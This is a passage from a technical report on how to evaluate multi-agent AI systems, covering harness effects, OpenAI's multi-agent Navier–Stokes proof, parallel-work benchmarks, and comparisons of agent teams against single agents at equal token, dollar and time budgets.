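where *G* is a system's general ability, *D* is its ability to delegate, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants estimated for each benchmark. If *c* is close to zero, the benchmark is mostly a test of general ability, whatever its name. Estimating these constants reliably takes scores from many different systems on several benchmarks, and so far only a few developers have published comparable results for trained orchestrators.

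### Revealed abilities and new ones

A harness does not change a model's weights, so if a better harness raises a model's score, one can argue that the model already had the ability. On No Priors, Brown gave the example of a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, which an internal OpenAI model disproved. Brown suggested that GPT-5.5, which was already public, could also disprove it with a suitable harness and enough compute. On this view, the original tests of GPT-5.5 underestimated it. Brown concludes that most developers' policies for testing dangerous abilities before release don't properly address how large a budget the tests should use.

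This argument is convincing when the harness supplies only general tools, such as a way to run code or start subagents. It is weaker when the harness does part of the task, for instance by describing the solution method in its instructions. If a harness contained the answers, any model that could copy them would appear to have the ability. An evaluator should therefore read the harness's instructions and test the old model in the same harness. If the old model also reaches 75%, the new release's gain came from the harness.

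Reinforcement learning raises a similar question, because it can make a model do reliably what it previously did only occasionally. An evaluator can check for this by running the earlier version many times on the same tasks. A few successes would mean that training made an existing ability more reliable, while hundreds of attempts without a success would strengthen the case for a new one. How much this difference matters in practice depends on whether a verifier is available. If there is a verifier that is easy to run, a user can repeat a task until a model with a 5% success rate solves it. Without one, a model that is right 5% of the time is almost useless, and raising that rate to 90% matters as much as a new ability would.

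Nobody retrained the agents that completed LP85, so no individual agent became more capable, but the team could do something that its members had never done alone. It makes more sense to attribute this ability to the whole system than to any one agent, and to specify the model, harness, number of agents and budget when claiming it.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had wondered whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a system of agents proved in September 2026 that this can happen when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

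A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion output tokens. If these totals refer to that group alone, the average agent wrote 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or one message for every 48,000 tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the Navier–Stokes work would cost about $6.5 million.

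The proof shows that this system can settle a question mathematicians had failed to settle for about 90 years, and the computer check removes any doubt that the proof is correct. But the system included people as well as agents. OpenAI's researchers gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When some agents solved a related problem, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They switched to a further-trained version of the model during the run. They also used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, including to the group that found the proof. So the result is only weak evidence of how well the agents divided the work by themselves.

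It also doesn't show that the number of agents mattered. The closest comparison is the Euler result, which took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours. A team of that size can therefore settle a major open question, but OpenAI had chosen Euler as an easier problem. To isolate the effect of team size, OpenAI would have to run the final model on Navier–Stokes with, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents, giving each team the same starting information and no access to the published proof.

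In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), the interview in which Brown gave the multi-agent method less than 10% of the credit, Patel asked whether 10,000 agents lose much by working in parallel. Brown replied that the science on teams of this size is not very good. Brown thinks a team uses compute less efficiently than one agent thinking for longer, because no agent in the team has the whole context, but works much faster.

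Brown knows unpublished details of the run and has no obvious reason to play down a method from Brown's own research field. But the 10% is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it is hard to interpret because the result may have depended on both the model and the number of agents. A weaker model might have failed with any number of agents. A single agent using the stronger model and writing 100 tokens a second would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens. It might need far fewer tokens, since 10,000 agents probably duplicated a lot of work, but nobody knows how many. Understanding AI suggests Brown may have meant that one agent would probably have found the proof eventually, in which case using many agents mainly made the search faster.

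### Whether speed is itself a capability

The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that adding agents helps a team finish sooner but helps much less with solving harder problems. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5.5 fit this view. Understanding AI reports that teams of 100 agents did far better than teams of 10 or 30 when all had two hours, but that the smaller teams caught up when they had longer. If a smaller team can get the same result by working longer, the extra agents have saved time without extending what the model can do.

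Speed arguably counts as a capability because people cannot always wait. A proof that takes 41 years is too slow for most purposes, and a security team that finds a flaw after an attacker has used it has failed. Speed can also lead to better models. Understanding AI gives the example of AI research, where agents that run many experiments in parallel may help produce a more intelligent successor, even though they don't become more intelligent themselves. But the experiments still take time, and Brown does not expect AI research to accelerate 100-fold soon, though a threefold acceleration is possible.

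Much of this disagreement depends on which resource is limited. If the limit is two hours, a faster team can finish tasks that a single agent cannot, which is a capability advance for anyone with that deadline. If the limit is 10 million tokens and there is no deadline, the same team may do no better than a single agent, or may do worse. If evaluators report scores under both limits, readers can use the score that fits their situation.

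## Choosing tasks that can show whether dividing the work helps

The choice of tasks can determine whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent. In a large study by researchers at Google and MIT, teams scored up to 81% higher than single agents on financial research and up to 70% lower on crafting items in the video game Minecraft. The models and team structures were the same for both tasks. A developer who tests only on tasks like financial research will report a gain even if the agent hasn't learned when to divide the work.

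### What makes a task informative

The most important property of a task is how much its parts depend on each other. When 45 of Anthropic's agents searched software for security flaws, an agent that missed a flaw didn't harm the others' work. Anthropic contrasts this with large software projects, where the parts depend on each other in ways that change as the project grows and coordination is much harder. A test with only independent parts can show that parallel work saves time, but not whether an agent notices dependencies.

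It also matters whether the agent has to work out how to divide the task. A request for the revenues of ten named companies already lists the subtasks, but an agent asked to write a program that behaves like an existing one has to decide what the parts are and how they will fit together.

Some tasks let an agent check its progress along the way. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 run records of single agents on Terminal-Bench tasks. In the third of runs with the least checking, 36% passed, compared with 74% in the third with the most. This is only a correlation, and work that is going well may be easier to check. But if a task offers no way to check a part, an orchestrator can't tell a good report from a bad one, and a failure is weak evidence of how well the orchestrator divided the work.

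The amount of information an agent must keep track of can favour either a team or a single agent. Over the single agents' runs, the share of earlier steps that were relevant to the current one fell from 33% to 14%. Separate contexts could remove some of the irrelevant steps, but they also have drawbacks. Shen and colleagues found that six multi-agent designs went off track 2 to 5 times as often as a single agent, nearly always by repeating something already tried. New subagents also made up to 2.3 times as many tool errors in their first two steps as later. A team should therefore do better when each part of the task has its own material, and worse when every part needs the same details.

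Finally, the tasks should be neither too easy nor too hard. A team can improve little on a single agent that already scores 95%, and a task that every system fails can't be used to tell good teams from bad ones.

### Google's study of 260 configurations

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled comparison of this kind. The original experiments tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each in five architectures on four benchmarks, for a total of 180 configurations. The latest version adds two benchmarks, tested with eight of the models, which brings the total to 260. Every architecture used the same tools and task prompts, and the researchers also aimed to match token budgets, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

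| Architecture | How the agents work | Mean success (%) | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 46.6 | 1.0 |
| Independent | Three agents work alone and the harness joins their answers | 37.0 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate in rounds | 47.7 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directs three subagents and checks their work | 46.3 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs subagents that can also message each other | 45.2 | 5.1 |

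The independent design is weaker than best-of-N, because nothing compares the three answers or picks the best one. The other designs have similar averages, but their results differ greatly between benchmarks. The percentages in brackets below are relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single agent (%) | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (analysts' questions) | 34.9 | Centralised (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
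| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | Decentralised (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | Decentralised (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4 | Independent (+1.7%) | Centralised (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug reports) | 52.2 | Hybrid (−2.1%) | Independent (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft (Minecraft crafting) | 56.8 | Hybrid (−39.1%) | Independent (−70.0%) |

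The run records suggest why Finance Agent and PlanCraft differ so much. A question about a merger splits easily into regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations, and three subagents can research these at the same time. In PlanCraft, an agent has to craft a target item from an inventory by making the right moves in the right order, and the game determines whether it succeeded. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the item. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the third job was necessary. The whole task took three steps, so this example shows the overhead of dividing a very small task as much as that of dividing a sequential one.

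Kim and colleagues estimated the error amplification figures from the tokens in the run records, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The value of 17.2 for independent teams therefore does not mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3. For example, the failure rate was 63.0% for independent teams and 53.4% for single agents, a ratio of 1.18. The ranking still makes sense, because an orchestrator can catch a subagent's mistake before it reaches the final answer. But error amplification did not significantly predict success by itself once the researchers had accounted for the other coordination measures.

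It is also doubtful that the budgets were equal. Single agents achieved 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens on the paper's scale and centralised teams 21.5, with almost the same success rate, so the centralised teams must have used about three times as many tokens. Extra tokens may therefore explain part of the gain on Finance Agent. The losses on PlanCraft are even more striking if the teams had more tokens to use.

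### Predicting when a team will help

Kim and colleagues used the results to fit a regression that predicts a configuration's success rate. Its inputs are the model's general ability, the numbers of tools and agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination, such as messages per turn. In the latest version its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation among configurations not used in the fitting. Measuring ability by each model's average single-agent score on the six benchmarks raises R² to 0.413. A regression using only general ability and the numbers of tools and agents reaches 0.360, so most of the predictive power comes from these simple inputs.

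The regression correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, but those configurations came from benchmarks already in its training data. Its predictions were less accurate for three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, which the researchers tested on BrowseComp-Plus. It predicted that the hybrid design would score highest with all three, at 56%. The hybrid teams scored 39% to 44%, and another design scored higher with each model.

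The study's best-known result is that adding agents is unlikely to help once a single agent scores above about 45%. This rule correctly predicted the effect of using teams in 15 of 16 pairings of a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench.

The statistical support for the threshold is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. They call it their most robust finding because the single agent's score remains a significant predictor in a stricter analysis that accounts for results from the same benchmark being related. This shows only that all systems do better where single agents do better. The term for diminishing returns from extra agents is not significant in the same analysis (*p* = 0.105). The 94% figure also comes from scores on just 20 tasks each, with a margin of error of about 20 points. Teams will probably look helpful when the single agent scores low by chance and harmful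 when it scores high by chance, so chance alone could produce some of this pattern. Workbench is an exception to the rule, since the decentralised teams gained slightly on a baseline of 62.9%.

The journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". It is useful as a selection rule because an evaluator who finds no gain on a benchmark where single agents score 80% has learned very little about the team.

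### What fixed teams cannot show about trained orchestrators

Kim and colleagues measured what happens when a harness makes a model work in a team. They did not train the models to coordinate, and in the main experiments they fixed each team's structure and size in advance, so no team could choose to leave a task such as crafting a diorite wall to one agent. A trained orchestrator could make that choice and would then score about as well as the single agent. The 70% loss on PlanCraft therefore shows how much an orchestrator can gain by choosing not to divide a task, rather than how a trained orchestrator would perform.

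The attempts were also very short by current standards, at 4,800 tokens. A single agent is nowhere near the limit of its context window at that length, so the study does not cover one of the main situations in which subagents help. The models date from 2025, and the researchers did not adapt the prompts to each one. *CooperBench* (2026) found a similar "curse of coordination" in programming, where cooperating agents did much worse than one agent with the same total workload. That result also describes the systems available at the time, and training might remove some of the difficulty.

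### Benchmarks for parallel work

Developers and researchers often use four other benchmarks to test parallel work, and each is suited to a different question.

**WideSearch** (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, that ask an agent to fill in a table from the web. One asks for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from 2010 to May 2025, a table of 533 rows. People took 2.3 hours per task on average and consulted 44 web pages. The strictest score is the success rate, which counts a table only if it is perfect. The English tables have 939 cells on average, so an agent that got each cell right 99.9% of the time would produce a perfect table in only about 39% of attempts. Most comparisons therefore use F1 scores for rows or single cells, which give credit for partly correct tables.

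In 2025 the best team of agents completed 5.1% of tables, the best single agent 4.5%, and people working alone 20%. The people had an item-level F1 of 82.4%. Moonshot AI's K2.5 swarm had reached 79.0% by February 2026, so there may be little room left to improve on item-level F1, though the human figure comes from only 20 tasks.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable, because a score can be the average of several runs or the best of them. *WideSeek-R1* (2026), a study of agents trained with reinforcement learning for this kind of search, gives both for four runs. Comparing one system's average with another's best can reverse a result. In Wong and colleagues' tests of Claude Sonnet 4, the team's average F1 was 62.2% and the single agent's was 57.9%, but the best of four single-agent runs averaged 66.7%. Picking the best run requires the answer key, which a user wouldn't have.

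WideSearch is a good test of whether working in parallel helps, but a weaker test of how well agents divide a task, because the prompt specifies the columns and the rows usually fall into obvious groups. In one task about admission to American and Australian universities, the prompt even specifies the two groups of universities.

Each **BrowseComp** question asks for a single obscure fact, and the score is the share answered correctly. The questions disguise the facts and link them together, so one discovery often determines what to search for next. Several agents can follow different leads, but they can't simply divide the answer among themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 scored above 84% even without subagents, so newer models probably have very little room to improve. Leaked answers are also a problem.

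**ProgramBench** (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a working program and its documentation, and asks it to write source code that produces the same behaviour. Its 200 tasks are made from open-source software, ranging from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg. The agent can run the original program but cannot read its code or use the internet. It receives no file layout and may use any programming language. Hidden tests, typically 770 per task, compare the new program's behaviour with the original's. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

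In May 2026, none of nine models fully solved any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of tasks. Much stronger models have appeared since, so an evaluator should measure a new single-agent baseline before using the benchmark. If systems fully solve few tasks, the evaluator can still rank them by the share of tests they pass, but Yang and colleagues warn that a single failed test may reveal a fundamental flaw.

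ProgramBench is the best of the four for testing decomposition. Several agents can investigate different features of the original program in parallel, but the parts they write must share data structures and conventions that nobody has specified. The agent can also check its work at any time by giving the original program and its own version the same input and comparing the outputs.

**Commit0** also asks agents to rebuild software, in this case Python libraries, but it supplies much of the plan. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent receives the file layout, function stubs and unit tests. The files suggest how to divide the work, the stubs show how the parts connect, and the tests show when each part is finished. An orchestrator could assign one file to each subagent without making any design decisions.

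Samway and colleagues found evidence of this difference when they varied which stage a lead agent delegated. Delegating the planning gave the best return on ProgramBench, while delegating the implementation was most effective on Commit0-Lite, a subset of 16 libraries. A good score on Commit0 can therefore show that agents write and join code well in parallel, but not that they can work out how to divide a project. Commit0-Lite is also nearly saturated, probably because models have seen these public libraries in training. A more informative experiment would run the same new projects with and without the skeleton. If a trained orchestrator does well only with the skeleton, it hasn't learned to divide the work itself.

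### A task set with three levels of dependence

None of these benchmarks can show by itself whether an agent has learned when to divide work. An evaluator needs some tasks with independent parts, some with partly dependent parts, and some with steps that must be done in order, and should sort them by drawing their task graphs before running any agents. Kim and colleagues gave each of their benchmarks a complexity score, but they based it partly on how much the teams' performance had dropped, so it can't independently predict the results. The scores for Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) were also almost the same, even though the results on those two benchmarks were opposite.

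The cleanest design keeps the subject and the amount of work constant and changes only the dependencies. Suppose a task consists of ten searches that take ten minutes each:

- **Independent:** find the revenues of ten companies. With enough agents, this takes 10 minutes.
- **Partly dependent:** find the largest supplier of each of five companies, then each supplier's revenue. This takes at least 20 minutes.
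- **Strictly sequential:** find a company's largest supplier, then that supplier's largest supplier, and so on for ten searches. This takes 100 minutes with any number of agents.

The three prompts look similar, so the agent can't use a task's topic or length to decide whether to delegate. Existing benchmarks can add more realistic tasks to each group. For the partly dependent group, *DeepWideSearch* (2025) combines the table-filling of WideSearch with a chain of reasoning. It has 220 questions, according to *A-MapReduce* (2026), and agents completed an average of 2.39% of them when the benchmark was released.

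| Group | Existing tasks | Expected result if the agent has learned when to divide | Sign that it hasn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | WideSearch | It starts several subagents early and matches the single agent's score in much less time | It works alone, or gives subagents overlapping jobs |
| Partly dependent | ProgramBench, DeepWideSearch | It settles the shared parts first, then divides the rest, and saves some time | It starts parts before their prerequisites exist, or the parts don't fit together |
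| Strictly sequential | PlanCraft, plus longer chains | It works alone, with about the same score, time and cost as the single agent | It starts subagents anyway, and the cost rises or the score falls |

The agent that divides the work may also score higher than the single agent on the first two groups, especially if the material would not fit in one context window. A clear gain on sequential tasks would suggest that the team had a larger budget or more attempts, or that the tasks were less sequential than the evaluator thought.

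Each group of tasks needs its own score, because gains in one group can cancel out losses in another. Google found both large gains and large losses from using a team, but the average effect across all its benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%. Single agents should succeed on perhaps 30% to 60% of the tasks in each group, so that a team has room to do better or worse. With 100 tasks per group, the margin of error for each score is about 10 points, half the margin for Google's 20-task samples.

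An orchestrator trained mostly on parallel work, as K2.5's was, is most likely to fail on sequential tasks. An evaluation should therefore include more than a few of them, even though nobody expects a team to win on them.

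## Giving one agent and many agents equal resources

A team's advantage over a single agent depends heavily on the resources the single agent is given. An early example is Anthropic's research system, which used hand-written delegation rules. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 directing Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone on an internal test of research questions. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing the search among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

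The team probably also used far more tokens. In Anthropic's usage data, single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%.

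The 80% and 90.2% figures come from different tests, and the 80% describes a correlation, so they don't show that tokens caused 80% of the gain. Anthropic thinks teams work mainly because they help a system use enough tokens, since several context windows hold more than one. But a single agent that clears or summarises its history can also use more tokens than one window holds. When Moonshot AI allowed this on BrowseComp, the single agent closed most of its gap with the K2.5 swarm. Anthropic published no score for a single agent, or for several independent ones, given the same token budget as the team.

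### Tokens, dollars, agent-hours and elapsed time

An evaluator can hold any of four resources equal, and each suits a different claim.

| Resource held equal | Claim it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The team gets a better result from the same amount of model output and input | Tokens differ in price, and reported counts can be wrong |
| Dollars | The team is the better purchase | The result depends on prices and on how the evaluator charges for hardware |
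| Agent-hours | A fixed number of agents achieves more by working together | Agents in a team may use more tokens per hour |
| Elapsed time | The team gets the result sooner | The team may cost many times as much |

Suppose an orchestrator and nine subagents work for an hour, use 5 million tokens and cost $30. A single agent given equal tokens also gets 5 million, however long it needs to use them. With equal agent-hours, it gets ten hours. With equal elapsed time, it gets one hour, in which it might use only 500,000 tokens and cost $3. If the team wins only the one-hour comparison, that shows it is useful under a deadline, but not that it uses computation better.

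In *Local Work, Global Progress*, Ilin and Richtárik (2026) report that a team of six agents finished planning routes for robots about twice as fast as a single agent, by the median. If all six worked throughout, the team used about three times as many agent-hours. This doesn't count against their claim, which is about elapsed time, and they say openly that they aren't trying to save money.

A team's advantage over a single agent can depend on whether the two are compared at equal time or equal spending. In *Evolving Agent Teams* (2026), a team and a single agent each had 20 hours to speed up software that runs a language model on Mac computers. By the deadline, the team had spent $509 and made the software 8.3% faster, while the single agent had spent $200 and made it 4.7% faster. The single agent was allowed to spend up to $1,000 but worked too slowly to do so. When the team had spent $200,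 after about 8 hours, its version was 5.6% faster, so the two were nearly equal for the same money. With only one run of each, the difference at $200 could easily be chance.

Evaluators usually test whether a team uses computation better than a single agent by giving both the same number of tokens, but some tokens cost more than others. Wang and colleagues list GPT-5.6-sol at $20 per million tokens written, $4 per million read and $0.40 per million cached from an earlier request. A team whose members keep rereading the same cached notes may therefore cost less than a team that uses fewer tokens but writes long messages. Evaluators should report written, read and cached tokens separately.

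Setting equal budgets in dollars allows comparisons between different models, but the result can depend on how researchers calculate the price. Wang and colleagues compared teams of Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, with five independent GPT-5.6-sol agents at the same total price. The Qwen teams won on four of eight tasks when the researchers based Qwen's price on the graphics processors it occupied, at about $18 per agent. When they priced the same work by tokens at list prices, Qwen's best configuration matched or beat GPT-5.6-sol on six of the eight.

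### Single agents at equal thinking tokens

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model writes while reasoning before its final answer. The single agent could spend the whole limit on one line of reasoning, while the teams divided it among their members. The questions came from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and required the models to connect several facts without using tools. The table gives the average accuracy of four models on both benchmarks.

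| System | Limit of 100 tokens (%) | 1,000 tokens (%) | 10,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Sequential: agents do planned steps in order | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Subtask-parallel: agents do independent parts side by side | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Parallel roles: solvers, a fact finder and a sceptic | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Debate: two agents answer and criticise each other | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
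| Ensemble: a judge picks from independent answers | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

At 1,000 tokens, the single agent led every team by at least 3 points. The subtask-parallel team, the design most similar to an orchestrator with subagents, trailed it by 4.9 points. Debate was the most consistent team design.

Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason to expect this result. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the messages that the members of a team pass to each other. Agents write *M* from *C*, so *M* cannot contain information about *Y* that *C* lacks:

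I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*).

Here I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and the rule is called the data processing inequality. It follows that the lowest possible error rate is no higher with *C* than with *M*, since an agent that has *C* could always write the same messages itself and then answer as the team would.

The argument compares the best possible use of *C* with the best possible use of *M*, so it assumes that a single agent uses its context perfectly. Real models overlook relevant details, especially in long contexts. The argument also leaves out the work of reasoning. A large number determines its prime factors, but a list of them is still useful to someone who would otherwise have to find them. A subagent's report can help an orchestrator in the same way. The inequality is a good reason to use a single agent by default when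 everything fits comfortably in its context, but it can't predict the outcome of a long task.

If an agent can effectively use only a degraded version of *C*, the inequality no longer guarantees that it will do at least as well as the team. To test this, Tran and Kiela corrupted the text that the models reasoned from and compared the single agent with the sequential team. When random tokens replaced 30% of the text, the single agent led 24.3% to 21.7%. At 70%, the team led 22.5% to 20.0%. Masking 70% of the text gave the team a smaller lead, while deleting text or adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences did not put the team clearly ahead. The experiment is only indirect evidence about a context window full of old tool results, because the corrupted text was the model's own reasoning rather than the question or any source documents.

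The teams' higher scores at the 100-token limit are a weaker exception than they appear, because at least one team exceeded the limit. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, the sequential team scored 65.4% with 281 reported thinking tokens, and the single agent scored 36.8% with 84.

Token use was not equal at the high limits either, because a limit only sets a maximum. With Qwen3 on FRAMES and a limit of 10,000, the single agent used an average of 1,307 thinking tokens and the debate team 4,061. The single agent scored slightly better with about a third of the tokens, which is strong evidence that it was more efficient. But nobody knows what it would have scored if it had made further attempts until it had used as many tokens as the team.

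Gemini's token counts were unreliable. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the service reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash used an average of 1,687 thinking tokens per MuSiQue question, but the reasoning it returned contained only about 359. The service may have counted reasoning that it did not show. Tran and Kiela therefore matched the limits they requested rather than the tokens used. Their results for open models are more convincing because researchers can count those models' tokens directly. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B answered 40.7% of MuSiQue questions correctly as a single agent, using 519 tokens on average, and 32.0% as a sequential team, using 788.

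Tran and Kiela conclude that the single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every limit above 100 tokens. In at least one case, this result depended on the prompt. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue and a limit of 5,000 tokens, debate scored 47.0% and the ordinary single agent 41.9%, a gap larger than the margins of error. Asking the single agent to consider several interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5%, close enough to debate's score to count as a tie.

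### Several attempts as the baseline

A single attempt is a weak baseline for a team that makes several. *PACE* (2026), a guide to comparing agents, illustrates this with invented numbers. A team uses 3,600 tokens per question and scores 70%, while a single attempt uses 500 tokens and scores 60%. A majority vote among three separate attempts scores 68% with 1,500 tokens. The vote closes 8 points of the team's 10-point lead with less than half the team's tokens. An evaluator can't credit even the remaining 2 points to teamwork without first giving the vote the same token budget as the team.

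*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), an ACL student workshop paper, used this stronger baseline. The study tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and estimated each method's computing time, including the time to move the model's weights within the hardware. One attempt scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times as much computing time, a majority vote reached 68.7%, debate 70.0% and mixture-of-agents 71.4%. In mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model answer, further copies read those answers and write new ones, and a final copy combines the new answers.

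This is reasonable evidence that exchanging answers can work better than voting, but each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead over voting could be mostly chance. Each score is also the method's best from a set of 34 configurations, which slightly favours methods with more settings to try. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting when the available resources are less than about three times what one attempt uses.

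The models probably explain much of the difference from Tran and Kiela's result, since a team helps more when one agent can't use the budget well alone. Llama 3.1 is not a reasoning model, so it gains little from a larger budget within one attempt, and extra computation has to go into more attempts or more agents. By contrast, all four models in Tran and Kiela's main comparison gained at least 6 points on MuSiQue when the single agent's limit rose from 100 to 1,000 tokens.

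In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared six published team designs with a single agent, using the same harness (BenchAgent) and model (GPT-4.1) for all of them. They ran each system three times on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, programming and other skills.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per question | Tokens relative to the single agent |
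|---|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.7 | 30,000 | 1.27 |
| Single agent | 76.7 | 23,700 | 1.00 |
| ChatEval | 74.9 | 103,000 | 4.34 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7 | 33,000 | 1.39 |
| Jarvis | 69.3 | 8,700 | 0.36 |
| CAMEL | 68.6 | 7,700 | 0.33 |
| AutoGen | 67.9 | 11,600 | 0.49 |

BenchAgent limits the steps in each call to an agent, but a team can make several such calls, so the table does not compare systems with equal budgets. ChatEval and LLM-Debate clearly did worse than the single agent, since they used more tokens and scored lower. Jarvis, CAMEL and AutoGen used at most half as many tokens as the single agent, and might have scored higher with more. EvoAgent, which generates and revises its agents' prompts, scored highest in all three runs, but it used 27% more tokens than the single agent, and about two thirds of its net gain came from one benchmark, BBH.

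Fu and colleagues also found an example of a team losing information. In one ChatEval run, they compared the first agent's answer with the team's final answer on 371 school mathematics problems. The discussion changed 36 correct answers to wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers to correct ones.

The ranking was different on GAIA's web-research questions. Jarvis, which plans a task and then assigns the parts to executors, scored 46.7% and the single agent 37.6%. Jarvis also used 28% fewer tokens, so a larger budget can't explain its lead. But the scores come from one run of 165 questions, and chance could produce a gap of 9 points. EvoAgent scored 36.4% with more than three times the single agent's tokens, so its gain on the other benchmarks did not carry over to GAIA.

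Some researchers match the number of calls to the model instead. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team of agents outscored a single agent by 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.80). When the team was allowed two to three times as much computation, both scored 0.739. Calls vary greatly in length, so matching them is less precise than matching tokens, but the team showed no gain even when allowed the extra computation.

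Tran and Kiela, Fu and colleagues, and Wunderlich and colleagues all tested models from 2025 or earlier, and prompted them to work in teams rather than training them to do so. Their results are a good reason to expect anyone who reports a gain from using many agents to have given a single agent the same budget. But we can't use those results to predict what a trained orchestrator would achieve on a task lasting several hours.

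### The expected best of several runs

When a task has a verifier, the natural baseline for a team of *N* agents is the best result from *N* agents working independently. If agents either pass or fail the task, this baseline is the chance that at least one of them passes. Many long tasks have graded scores instead, such as the speed of a program, and the baseline is then the expected best score of *N* runs.

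Running *N* agents once gives only one, possibly lucky, best score. A better method is to run a larger pool of agents, take every possible group of *N* from it and average the groups' best scores. Suppose five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. The expected score of one run is the mean, 5.4. There are ten possible pairs, and the best score is 9 in four of them, 7 in three, 5 in two and 4 in one. The expected best of two runs is therefore

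(4 × 9 + 3 × 7 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 4) / 10 = 7.1.

The same calculation gives 8.0 for three runs, 8.6 for four and 9 for all five. Each extra run adds less than the one before, with gains of 1.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 points.

The general formula saves listing the groups. If a pool has *L* runs with scores sorted from the lowest, *v*₁, to the highest, *v*_L, then

expected best of *N* = Σ *v*ᵢ · choose(*i* − 1, *N* − 1) / choose(*L*, *N*), summed from *i* = *N* to *L*,

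where choose(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* items from *a*. Run *i* is the best in a group exactly when the other *N* − 1 members come from the *i* − 1 runs below it.

The estimate is reliable only when the pool is much larger than *N*. If *N* equals the size of the pool, there is only one group, and the "expected" best is just the highest observed score. The method also assumes that someone can identify the best run. Without a verifier, a user must rely on a vote or a judge, and will usually get a score below the expected best.

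### Ten teams of ten against 100 agents

Wang and colleagues used this method to compare three ways of organizing 100 agents: 100 independent agents, ten separate teams of ten, and one team of 100. The teams had no hierarchy. The researchers tested Qwen3.8-27B on 12 automatically scored tasks, ranging from writing fast code for graphics processors to mathematical proofs. Agents worked for 12 hours on every task except one, which lasted six. For each task, the researchers collected about 100 runs of independent agents and about ten runs of ten-agent teams.

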